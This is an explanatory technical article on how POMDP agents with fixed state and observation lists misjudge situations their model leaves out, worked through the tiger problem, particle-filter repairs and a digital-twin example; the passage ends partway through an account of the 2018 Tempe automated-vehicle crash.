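# How a POMDP with fixed states and observations fails in situations its model leaves out, and how this can be detected

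## What does a POMDP fix before it is put to use?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must act repeatedly without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The agent receives observations that depend on the state but seldom determine it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a medical decision-support system that works from lab results and symptoms while the disease stays hidden. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) lists bridge inspection, robot navigation, treatment planning and spoken dialogue among the applications. In each of them, someone specifies beforehand which states and observations are possible and how probable each is. The agent can later meet a situation that this specification leaves out, and what it does then depends largely on the states, observations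 and probabilities it was given.

Åström described the general POMDP framework for discrete states in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought it from operations research into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998), and illustrated it with a small puzzle about a tiger.

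A POMDP has these parts:

- S, the state space: a finite list of the situations the world can be in.
- A: a finite list of the actions open to the agent.
- Ω: a finite list of the observations the agent can receive.
- T, the transition function: T(s' | s, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s.
- O, the observation function: O(o | s', a) is the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s'.
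- R, the reward function: a number for each action in each state, negative for costs.
- γ, the discount factor: a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which the planner multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T and R, that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state's description.

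For any state and action, the probabilities of the listed observations add up to one, and so do the probabilities of the listed next states, which leaves no probability for anything else. The definition of a POMDP therefore requires closed lists, however careful the designer is. Here, a fixed model means a POMDP whose designer sets the lists and tables before use and doesn't change them afterwards.

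### The belief update

Since the agent never sees the state, it keeps a belief, written b, which gives a probability for each state on the list. A belief holds more information than a single best guess. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of a building, on either the fourth or the seventh floor. Choosing a sensible next move may require considering both floors. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible belief.

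After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent computes a new belief b' by Bayes' rule:

b'(s') = O(o | s', a) × Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum over all listed states s applies the transition function to the old belief, giving the probability that the world is now in s' before the agent considers the new observation. The update then multiplies this probability by O(o | s', a), the probability of observing o if action a has led to s'. This raises the probability of states in which o is common relative to those in which it is rare.

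The denominator is the same for every s', and its job in the formula is to make the new beliefs add up to one. Written out, as Spaan does, it is the sum of the numerators over all listed states:

Pr(o | b, a) = Σ O(o | s', a) Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

where the outer sum runs over s' and the inner one over s. Each term is the probability that the world lands in s' and then produces o. Added together, the terms give the probability of o itself, averaged over everything the agent holds possible. The agent could have worked this number out before o arrived, which is why it has the name predictive probability.

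Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the belief sums up the whole history, so no further detail about past actions and observations would improve the agent's estimate of the state. They also say that the belief gives the true probabilities of the states because the agent computes it from a correct transition and observation model. If the model is incorrect, the agent can still compute a belief in the same way, but the probabilities are no longer guaranteed to be true.

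### The tiger problem

An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Each time it listens, it receives a reward of −1 and hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85.

| | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for listening | −1 | −1 |
| Reward for opening the left door | −100 | +10 |
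| Reward for opening the right door | +10 | −100 |
| Probability of a growl from the left after listening | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Probability of a growl from the right after listening | 0.15 | 0.85 |

Listening does not move the tiger. Opening either door ends the round. The tiger then moves to the left or right side with probability 0.5 each, and what the agent hears at that moment carries no information.

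The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 in each side, then listens and hears a growl from the left. For "tiger on the left" the numerator is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and for "tiger on the right" it is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. The predictive probability is their sum, 0.5, and the new belief in the left side is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. A second growl from the left gives numerators of 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The predictive probability is now 0.745, higher than before because the agent already believed the tiger was probably on the left, and the belief rises to 0.97. If the second growl had come from the right, the two numerators would have been equal and the belief would have returned to 0.5. Opposite growls cancel, so the belief depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard from one side than from the other.

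At a belief of 0.5, opening a door has an expected reward of (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, far worse than the −1 for listening. After one growl, opening the door on the opposite side has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than listening. When growls from one side lead by two, this rises to about +6.7. These calculations cover only one step, but the full calculation by Kaelbling and colleagues, with discounting and no fixed end, gives the same stopping point. An agent that starts at a belief of 0.5 listens until growls from one side lead by two, then opens the other door.

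If the model is right, an agent following this rule listens an average of about 2.7 times per round, opens the tiger's door in about 3 rounds out of 100, and earns roughly 4 points per round before discounting.

The rule depends on the numbers in the table. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the best policy was to wait for a lead of five. They also showed that the agent can run without computing beliefs, using only a counter for the lead. This saves computation, but such an agent has 0.85 built into its behaviour and no longer calculates the predictive probability of anything it hears.

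### Who supplies the lists and tables

Kaelbling and colleagues define planning as starting from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and leave obtaining that model to other work. In practice, an expert writes the model by hand, or somebody estimates part of it from data.

*Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (Najafi and Mirzaei, 2026) is an example of the second route. It uses a POMDP to decide when to repair a digital twin, a computer model of a physical system that is kept up to date with sensor data. The POMDP has four states: normal operation, noisy sensors, a mismatch between the twin and the physical system, and drift. Its observations are a classifier's labels for these same four conditions. The observation probabilities come from the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each label to each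 true condition. The transition probabilities without intervention come from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers unseen states from a series of measurements. In simulation, the resulting policy recovered about 95% of the performance of an agent that always knows the true condition, but the simulated twin only moved among the four listed conditions. The model has no state or label for a fifth kind of fault, so the classifier would have to give it one of the four existing labels.

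Newer tools automate more of the work. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) had a large language model write the transition, observation and reward functions as program code. The language model started from ten recorded runs of each task and revised the code according to how well the predicted observations matched the recorded ones. Unlike its closest predecessor, the method never needs to see the true states. Yet the formal statement of the problem takes the state space, actions, observations and discount factor as given, and the language model receives them as a typed template to fill in. A person therefore still decides which states and observations the model can assign probabilities to.

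Designers also have a strong reason to keep the lists short. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that planning in a general POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues found their own exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, though with approximations they reached a very good solution for a hallway with 89 states and 16 observations. Approximate planners have since handled far larger models, but the tables still grow quickly. The tiger problem needs 12 transition probabilities and 12 observation probabilities over its three actions, while the hallway needs 7,921 transition probabilities for each action, and someone has to specify or estimate every one. Merging two similar situations or dropping a rare one is therefore often reasonable, since the omission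 does harm only if the dropped situation occurs.

The same tables appear under other names in active inference, a theory from neuroscience and cognitive science that treats perception and action as a single process of approximate Bayesian inference. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes the discrete form of the theory, in which the agent's model is a POMDP. The observation function is a matrix called A, with one column per state and one row per observation, and the transition function is a stack of matrices called B, one for each action. A distribution over preferred states or observations replaces rewards. For listening in the tiger problem, A has the columns (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85). An active inference agent usually learns the entries of A and B from experience, but the finite lists of states and observations set the number of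 rows and columns, so what holds for the lists of a POMDP also holds for A and B. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) adds the assumption that the true probabilities behind both tables stay the same over time.

### Three kinds of departure from the model

The world can depart from a fixed model through changed probabilities, through an unmodelled observation or through an unmodelled state.

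A change in probabilities makes the numbers in the model's tables wrong but leaves its lists of states and observations correct. Suppose rain on the roof lowers the reliability of listening to 0.65. The tiger is still on the left or the right, and the agent still hears one growl at a time. After the agent hears two more growls from one side than the other, the tiger is on that side with probability 0.78, but the agent's belief is still 0.97 because it still uses the old reliability. Learning from experience can in principle repair this kind of error, because the existing tables could describe the rainy world correctly with different entries.

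An unmodelled observation is an input that the model leaves out of its list of observations or treats as impossible. For example, the agent may listen and hear a bark, or growls from both sides at once, when the observation function has no entry for either.

An unmodelled state is a situation that matches none of the listed states, such as a tiger behind each door. Every sound the agent hears may still be a growl from the left or the right, both of which are in the model, and the belief update will keep dividing probability between two false states.

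The distinction draws on *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes what is new in the world, what is new in the agent's sensor data, and what the agent itself treats as new. A shift in probabilities can count as novelty in the world even if no new object appears. The paper calls novelty in the world imperceptible if it leaves no trace in the observations. Agent novelty requires that the agent cannot match the input to any state it knows, or that it assigns the input to a special state reserved for novel inputs. An agent that confidently matches the input to the wrong known state, as the agent facing two tigers does with every growl, has therefore encountered no agent novelty.

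The kinds of departure can occur separately. A transmission glitch can produce a new reading from a familiar scene, and two tigers can produce only readings that are individually familiar. Over many rounds, however, the mixture of growls may look odd. Boult and colleagues allow for this by defining novelty in observations against all past experience.

Not every departure from the model does harm. Boult and colleagues tested agents on a standard control task, keeping a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. Moderate changes to gravity or the pole's length did not affect the performance of an agent that kept simulating the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did, because it changed which push was right. An error in the model harms performance only when it changes the best action, and an agent that cannot tell its model is wrong cannot tell whether the error is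 harmful.

Their definitions compare the world with what the agent has encountered before, whereas a POMDP can compare it only with its fixed list of states. A state may be missing from that list because it arose after the design was finished, the designer never thought of it, or the designer left it out to keep the problem solvable. The belief update treats all three omissions the same way.

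## What does the belief update do with something the model leaves out?

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem listens and hears a bark. If the observation function has no entry for barks, the program has no number to put into Bayes' rule, and it stops with an error unless a programmer has handled this case. If the designer listed barks but gave them probability zero in both states, the numerator for each state is zero times the old belief in that state. The denominator is the sum of the numerators, which is also zero. Zero divided by zero is undefined, so the model implies nothing about where the tiger is after a bark.

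The same thing can happen with an ordinary growl. Suppose the designer sets the reliability of listening to 1 instead of 0.85. After one growl from the left, the belief is 1 for the left side and 0 for the right. If the next growl comes from the right, the numerators are 0 × 1 for the left and 1 × 0 for the right, so both are zero. The growl and both states are on the model's lists, but the belief has ruled out the only state that could explain the growl. Once a state's probability is exactly zero, only the transition function can raise it, by moving probability in from another state. Listening does not move the tiger, so the probability stays at zero whatever growls follow.

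If the denominator in Najafi and Mirzaei's digital-twin model is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, their program gives each of the four listed conditions a probability of one quarter. In the tiger problem, the equivalent step would reset an agent's belief from 0.97 to 0.5. The agent would lose everything it had learned from earlier growls, learn nothing from the bark, and continue with the same model.

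### Beliefs stored as samples

The exact update sums over every listed state, which takes too long in a large problem. Silver and Veness's *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* introduced POMCP, a planner that avoids this sum and can play a version of the video game Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states. POMCP stores the belief as a collection of sampled states, or particles, and the share of particles in a state represents that state's probability.

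To update the belief, the program picks a particle at random and runs it through a simulator of the POMDP, using the action the agent took. The simulator returns a new state and a simulated observation. If the simulated observation matches the real one, the program keeps the new state, and otherwise it discards it. It repeats this until it has a full set of particles. In the tiger problem, after a real growl from the left, a "tiger on the left" particle is kept 85% of the time and a "tiger on the right" particle 15% of the time. If the belief began with equal numbers of each, about 85% of the particles the program keeps will have the tiger on the left, which agrees with Bayes' rule.

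The simulator produces only growls, so no particle passes after a bark. The loop as described then never finishes, and a program that limits the number of attempts ends up with an empty belief.

POMCP can also run out of particles when the model is right. To save computation, it reuses the simulations it ran while planning. It stores the simulated states by the actions and observations that led to them, and when the real observation arrives, it uses the matching states as its new belief. If an observation has a predictive probability of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 simulations of the chosen action never produce it, which would leave the new belief with no particles. An empty belief can therefore mean that the model is wrong or that the planner drew too few samples. The published repairs address the shortage of samples.

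Silver and Veness replenish the belief by adding altered copies of existing particles, which they call reinvigoration. In their experiments with Pac-Man and Battleship, a planner that ran n simulations added n/16 altered particles after each move. For Battleship, the program swapped ships or moved up to four of them to new positions, provided the layout was legal. For Pac-Man, it moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the result if it was consistent with the last observation. This helps when the particles have the ghosts in the wrong places, but it would not help if a fifth ghost entered the maze, because every altered particle would still have four.

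JuliaPOMDP's *Handling Particle Depletion*, a documentation page for an open-source software library, covers the case in which every particle has zero weight. A particle's weight depends on how probable the real observation is in that particle's state. When all the weights are zero, the example code draws a new set of particles from the task's initial distribution. If a robot started at the front door and has since crossed the building, this puts every particle back at the front door. The page recommends that users write a rule for their own problem that injects more appropriate particles, but such a rule can only inject states that the simulator can represent.

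*Information-Guided Planning* (do Carmo Alves, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes a more selective repair. The agent estimates the probability of the real observation from the share of simulations that produced it. It keeps that share of its old particles and draws the rest uniformly from states that can generate the observation. If 20% of the simulations produced it, a belief of 1,000 particles keeps 200 and gains 800 new ones. If none did, all 1,000 are new. This lets the agent recover from an observation that is rare but listed in the model. However, in a model with thousands of equally likely observations, every one of them has a low probability, so the agent replaces most of its particles at every step even when nothing is wrong. The method also can't handle an observation the model leaves out, such as a bark, because there are no states in the model that can generate it.

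In *Observation Adaptation via Annealed Importance Resampling for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) move the particles instead of replacing them. They address the case where most particles get negligible weights because the observation is very informative or was unlikely under the current belief. Their planner introduces the observation gradually by raising its probability in each state to a small power, then increasing that power to one. As the power increases, the planner moves the particles towards states that make the observation more likely. But zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so if the observation has a probability of zero in every state, there are no such states to move the particles towards.

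A plan can also lack a branch for an observation, which is a separate problem from an empty belief. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) builds each plan from a limited number of sampled scenarios, 500 in the experiments, and includes only the observations that occur in them. After any other observation, the plan switches to a default policy, which can be as simple as always moving east. One test robot has a laser range finder with about 1.5 million possible readings, so any given plan leaves out nearly all the readings that the robot's model allows. The robot normally makes a new plan at every step anyway, starting from its updated belief. *DESPOT* uses a standard particle filter for that update, so an observation the model leaves out, such as a bark, would give every particle a weight of zero.

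### Small probabilities in place of zeros

Designers can avoid the zero denominator by not putting zeros in the tables. In the 2017 mailing-list thread *Particle deprivation*, a user of the Julia software asked how to stop the particles from collapsing onto a single wrong state. Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on decision-making under uncertainty, suggested using more particles or "a broader observation and transition model". A common way to broaden a table is smoothing, which replaces each zero with a small number ε and adjusts the other entries so that the probabilities still sum to one.

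Suppose the designer sets the probability of a bark to ε = 0.001 in both states, and the agent hears a bark when its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97. The numerators are 0.001 × 0.97 and 0.001 × 0.03, the denominator is 0.001, and the new belief is again 0.97. Any other positive value of ε gives the same result because it cancels. Ignoring the bark is reasonable if it came from a dog in the street, but the agent would also ignore a bark that meant the room no longer contained a tiger. The only trace of the bark is the low denominator, which a separate test could use as a warning.

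If the two small numbers differ, the bark counts as evidence. Say the designer enters 0.001 for "tiger on the left" and 0.0001 for "tiger on the right", without much thought, since both are close to zero. In the model, the bark is then ten times as probable with the tiger on the left, so hearing it raises the belief that the tiger is on the left from 0.5 to 0.91. A growl from the left, the sound the designer studied, raises that belief from 0.5 to only 0.85. One bark followed by one growl from the left brings it to 0.98, and the agent opens the right door.

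Differences like this can arise even when the designer treats every state alike. Suppose the table comes from recordings, 1,000 with the tiger on the left and 100 with it on the right, and none contains a bark. A standard form of smoothing adds one to the count of every sound in every state. The probability of a bark becomes 1/1,003 with the tiger on the left and 1/103 with it on the right. A bark then raises the belief that the tiger is on the right from 0.5 to 0.91, only because the designer made fewer recordings with it there. With this method, an observation missing from the data will tend to count as evidence for whichever listed state has the least data. That state is often a fault or an emergency, since data on these are usually scarcer than data on normal operation.

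Sensor models that use a bell curve contain no exact zeros, but they can behave similarly. Suppose a sensor's readings average 0 in one state and 1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the agent starts out considering the two states equally likely. A typical reading of 1 raises its belief in the second state from 0.5 to 0.62. A reading of 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer average, so it is very unlikely under either state. But it is about 13,000 times as probable under the second state as under the first, so it raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.9999. Readings even further from what the designer expected would make the agent more certain still.

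### Labels from a closed list

In many systems, the POMDP never receives the raw signal. For example, a program between the microphone and the agent might compare the loudness on the two sides and report either "left" or "right". A bark from the left then arrives as "left", and the agent's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.85, as it would after a growl. The observation function doesn't need to give barks a probability of zero or a small ε, because the agent never receives "bark" as an observation.

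The digital twin that Najafi and Mirzaei studied has this structure. Its classifier uses residuals, the differences between the outputs of the twin and those of the physical system. Every 0.02 seconds, it labels them with one of four conditions, such as normal operation or drift. It models the residuals under each condition with bell curves and picks the sequence of conditions that makes the data most probable. It always picks a sequence, even if every sequence makes the data extremely improbable.

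Suppose the machine develops a fault outside the list, such as an actuator that occasionally sticks, and the residuals fit drift poorly, but better than they fit the other three conditions. The classifier then labels the fault as drift. According to the observation table, it labels real drift correctly about 99.6% of the time, and Najafi and Mirzaei found that the belief shifts to drift within one or two observations of a real change. The belief would shift to drift just as quickly when the fault is a mislabelled sticking actuator.

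The observation table accounts for the classifier's known mistakes. For example, the classifier labels about 79% of frames from noisy sensors as normal. A "normal" label is therefore only about 1.26 times as probable under normal operation as under noisy sensors, so it does little to shift the belief between the two. The table has no row for a sticking actuator, so the POMDP has no information about which labels to expect from one or how far to discount them. A classifier with higher accuracy on the four listed conditions could make this worse, because a label with a lower error rate in the table moves the belief further, even when the actual condition is not in the model.

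This arrangement also makes the safeguard against a zero denominator almost useless. Najafi and Mirzaei smoothed their transition table so that the system can move from any condition to any other, with a probability of at least 0.001 per step if no one intervenes. Each label has a probability of at least 0.21 under its own condition. Using their published numbers for single time steps, the predictive probability of a label never falls below about 1 in 10,000, whatever the current belief and action. A computer would not round a number that large to zero. The reset to equal probabilities would therefore not occur for a sticking actuator or any other fault that reaches the POMDP as one of the four labels.

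### Two tigers

Suppose both doors hide a tiger, and each tiger is equally likely to growl. The agent hears one growl at a time, and hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. The probability that it hears a growl on the left is therefore 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.5.

The agent stops listening when growls from one side lead by two. With a tiger behind each door, every growl is equally likely to come from the left or the right, so the lead follows a symmetric random walk. In each pair of growls, there is a 0.5 probability that both come from the same side and the agent stops. Otherwise they cancel and the lead returns to zero. The agent therefore needs two pairs on average, or four listens. When it stops, it is 97% sure that one door has no tiger behind it, and it opens that door and receives a penalty of 100.

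A more cautious rule is to wait for a larger lead. A symmetric random walk takes n² steps on average to reach a lead of n, so a lead of three takes nine listens and a lead of five takes 25.

| Lead required | Belief when the agent stops | Average listens with one tiger | Average listens with two tigers | Chance of opening a tiger's door with one tiger | Chance with two tigers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
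| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | 4 | 3.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | 9 | 0.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 7.1 | 25 | 0.02% | 100% |

Listening longer makes the agent safer when there is only one tiger, but when there is a tiger behind each door, it just delays the agent and makes it more confident that the door it opens is safe.

The probabilities in a belief must add up to 1 over the listed states. Najafi and Mirzaei describe their agent as confident when one of its four probabilities is near 1 and the others are near 0, but the four add up to 1 even when none of the conditions is present. A belief can therefore measure only how much better one listed state explains the observations than the others do (relative fit), not how well any of them explains the observations (absolute fit).

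Suppose the agent hears 20 growls, 11 from the left and 9 from the right. The probability of that exact sequence is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ if the tiger is on the left and about 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ if it is on the right. The ratio is 32 to 1, which gives a belief of 0.97 in the left side, the same as after just two growls from the left. With two tigers, the probability of the sequence is 0.5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 150 times higher than with one tiger on the left. The belief does not reflect this, because each pair of opposite growls multiplies the probability of the data by 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 under both listed states, and dividing by the denominator removes this common factor, just as it removed ε when the bark was equally improbable on both sides.

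Short sequences give less reason for suspicion. In half of all rounds with two tigers, the first two growls come from the same side. If both come from the left, their probability is 0.72 with a single tiger on the left but only 0.25 with two tigers, so the false state fits what the agent has heard better than the true one does. Even an agent that measured absolute fit would find nothing wrong in such a round, and would need to compare many rounds to detect the second tiger.

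The agent also doesn't become less certain if it keeps listening without opening a door. After 100 growls from two tigers that growl equally often, there is only about an 8% chance that the agent has heard the same number from each side. Otherwise, one side leads by at least two growls, which makes the agent at least 97% sure that there is a single tiger on that side. The average lead is about eight, which corresponds to a belief of 0.999999. Because the lead can change sides, the agent can be nearly certain of the left at one time and nearly certain of the right later. If the left tiger growls more often, say 60% of the time, the agent hears 57% of growls from the left, and its belief in "tiger on the left" approaches 1 as it keeps listening.

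This is different from starting with a bad guess. The textbook chapter *Beliefs* warns that a strong initial belief in states far from the true one can lead to poor estimates even after many observations. In the original problem, suppose the only tiger is on the right, but the agent starts out 99% sure it is on the left. With a reliability of 0.85, the agent will favour the right side once it has heard three more growls from the right than from the left, which takes about four listens on average. With two tigers, the same lead only moves the agent's belief from one false state to the other.

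## How does a wrong belief lead to a costly or dangerous action?

A policy takes the belief as its only input. Once the agent in the tiger problem is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, it opens the right door, whether the growls came from one tiger or two. Its reward depends on what is actually behind that door.

With a single tiger, the agent's expected reward for opening a door is 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7. It first listens 2.7 times on average, losing 1 point each time, so it gains about 4.0 points per round. With a tiger behind each door, it listens four times on average and then always receives −100, for an average total of −104.

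The two results are 108 points apart. If a fraction q of all rounds has two tigers, the agent earns an average of 4.0 − 108q points per round, which falls to zero when q is about 0.037, or one round in 27. A situation can therefore be rare enough for a designer to leave out and still cause losses that cancel everything the agent earns the rest of the time. An agent that knew about both tigers could keep listening. Each listen loses one point, so it could listen 100 more times before losing as much as it would by opening a door.

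The error does not show in the agent's own estimate. The agent calculates the expected reward from its belief and the reward table, so it expects 6.7 on opening in both cases. Waiting for more evidence widens the gap between estimate and outcome. With two tigers, an agent that waits for a lead of three expects 9.4 on opening but ends the round at −109 on average. With a lead of five, it expects almost 10 and ends at −125.

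The −100 penalty also does not change the agent's belief, because the standard belief update uses actions and observations but not rewards. If there are two tigers again in the next round, the agent repeats the mistake.

### Why a confident agent stops looking

Listening earns no reward itself, so it is worth its penalty only if it might lead the agent to choose a better door. An agent that always knew where the single tiger was would receive 10 for opening a door, while an agent that opens the wrong door receives −100. Perfect information therefore raises the expected reward by 110 times the probability that the agent would otherwise open the wrong door.

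| Lead in growls | Belief in the likelier side | Most that further information could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.6 |

At a lead of three, even perfect information is worth less than the reward lost by listening once, so according to the model, no amount of further listening can produce a net gain. At a lead of two, perfect information is worth 3.3. A single growl provides only part of that value, and each listen also delays the rewards of later rounds, so the best policy stops listening there.

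If the model is right, stopping at this point is efficient. With two tigers, the most useful information would be that the second tiger exists, since knowing this would keep the agent from losing 100 points. The agent gives this information no value because a second tiger has zero probability in its model. It stops gathering evidence after as few as two growls, just before it makes the mistake with the largest penalty.

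More observation alone would not prevent this. If the agent could look behind the right door before choosing, it would see a tiger, conclude with certainty that the left door was safe, and open it. A perfect sensor helps only if the agent can also question the assumption that there is only one tiger.

### When a wrong belief does no harm

Sometimes the correct action in an unmodelled state is the same as in the state the agent mistakes it for. If both tigers are behind the left door, the agent hears growls mostly from the left and opens the right door, which is correct even though the agent is wrong about the number of tigers.

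A misreading can even leave the agent better off than it expected. Suppose the room has no tiger and a reward behind each door, and the growls come from the street, equally often from either side. The agent listens four times on average, becomes 97% sure that a tiger is behind one door, opens the other and receives 10. It ends the round with an average of 6 points, more than the 4.0 it averages when its model is correct. An agent that knew there was no tiger would have opened a door immediately and kept all 10 points, so the misreading loses the agent only the 4 points deducted for listening.

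The growls in this empty room follow the same probabilities as the growls of two tigers, so they lead to the same belief and the same action. But the round ends at +6 on average in the empty room and at −104 with two tigers. Neither the agent's confidence nor the sounds it hears indicates which outcome is coming. To judge whether a misreading is dangerous, somebody has to know the reward of each action in the state that the model leaves out.

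The same applies to the digital twin that Najafi and Mirzaei studied. Suppose its classifier labels a sticking actuator as drift. The wrong label does no harm if the repair for drift also frees the actuator. Otherwise, the agent pays for a repair that leaves the fault in place.

### What theory guarantees

Errors in the probabilities can also lead to losses. When rain lowers the reliability of listening to 0.65, an agent that still relies on the old table loses about 18 points per round. Theoretical results on the effects of such errors generally require the true process to be close to the model. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) reviews earlier work on incorrect transition functions. That work shows that, under certain continuity conditions, performance under the wrong model approaches the best possible as the model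 approaches the true process, but it typically doesn't show how quickly.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, give an explicit bound on the error in the belief. They study how to learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of recorded behaviours when the learner has to infer the hidden states with an imperfect POMDP. They compare the belief computed from the learned tables with the belief computed from the true tables, using the same actions and observations. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two beliefs assign to any set of states. It is 0 when the beliefs are identical and 1 when no state is possible under both.

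In the notation used here, their bound on the expected distance after t steps is:

(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α) × B × [δ_O + (3 − 2κ_O) / 2 × δ_T]

The terms δ_O and δ_T measure the errors in the parameters of the observation and transition functions, and B limits how strongly those parameters can affect the probabilities. Each belief update adds new error because the parameters are wrong, and α limits how much of the earlier error carries over. If α is below 1, old errors fade and the total error stays bounded however long the agent runs.

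The value of α depends on how much the listed states resemble one another:

α = (1 − κ_T) × (4 − 3κ_O)

κ_O is the overlap between the observation probabilities of the two states that overlap least, calculated by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each observation. κ_T is the corresponding overlap between the next-state probabilities from two different states under the same action. When κ_T is high, the next state depends little on the current one, so an old mistake about the state soon stops mattering.

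The tiger problem doesn't satisfy the condition. For listening, κ_O is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3. The tiger stays where it is, so κ_T is zero and α is 3.1. If the tiger changed sides 40% of the time between growls, κ_T would be 0.8 and α would be 0.62. The accumulated error could then be at most about 2.6 times the error added in one step. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too conservative when the state changes slowly or almost deterministically, as in many diagnostic problems, where the hidden fault or disease stays the same while the agent collects evidence.

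The theorem has other assumptions that matter more here:

- The true process uses the same lists of states and observations as the learned model, and some setting of the model's parameters describes it exactly.
- The learned parameters are close to that true setting.
- The probabilities have a log-linear form, which means that each is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features.
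- Both beliefs start from the same initial probabilities and follow the same sequence of actions.

The first assumption rules out a missing state. If the room holds two tigers, neither "left" nor "right" describes it correctly, however reliable listening is, so there are no true parameter values from which to measure δ_O or δ_T. Adding "two tigers" to the list of states for comparison does not make the bound hold. The correct belief would eventually put nearly all its probability on the new state, while the agent's belief would keep all of its probability on the other two. The distance between them would approach 1, the maximum, and more growls would not reduce it.

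Zolnouri and Cayci's bound assumes that both agents take the same actions, which restricts the result even when the lists of states and observations are complete. A small error in the belief can make one agent open a door while the other keeps listening, and from then on their histories differ. The analysis doesn't cover this divergence, so it bounds the error in belief that wrong tables cause, but not the effect of that error on the agent's actions.

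*Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) studies how finely a planner must distinguish between beliefs to make reliable decisions. It does not claim that its model describes the true system exactly, and it treats any mismatch as a separate error that its guarantee does not cover.

### A correct calculation on the wrong model

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) make a similar admission in *Belief-State Engine* about a system that combines a POMDP with a large language model. Their program updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and the language model chooses an action using only the resulting probabilities, without seeing past actions and observations. They prove that the combination is a valid policy for the POMDP, though not necessarily the best one.

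In a test on the tiger problem, the language model GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average when given the calculated belief, and opened the safe door in 38 of 40 rounds. When it saw only the latest observation, or kept its own description of the situation in words, it never listened and succeeded in 32 of 40 rounds. The test was small, and a separate run of the belief-based version with the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 rounds. On a larger task with 64 states, the differences in reward were too uncertain to rank the methods. The tiger results suggest that, when the POMDP is correct, an explicit belief can stop a language model from acting too early.

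Chattopadhayay and Halder write that "none of the guarantees survive" when the POMDP is misspecified, and that classical planners have the same weakness. Their program records any observation with a predictive probability of zero and flags it for a human operator, but then continues with an arbitrary belief fixed in advance. They describe this as a diagnostic, not a safeguard. It would catch a bark that the model treats as impossible, but not two tigers that produce only ordinary growls.

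Hiding the record also removes a possible reason to doubt the POMDP. The language model receives the same belief after 11 growls from the left and 9 from the right as after two from the left, so it cannot detect that the longer sequence is unusual for a single tiger. The proof depends on this restriction to beliefs, which does no harm if the POMDP is correct, but if it is wrong, the discarded details may be the only evidence of the problem.

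### The Tempe collision

On 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, sets out how the software classified her from moment to moment. The investigators do not describe the software as a POMDP, but it resembled one in having a fixed list of object classes and an expected behaviour for each.

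The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted the object's path from its recent movement and a typical goal for its class. For example, it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

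The software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
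| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the class had changed |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, because the class had changed |
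| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
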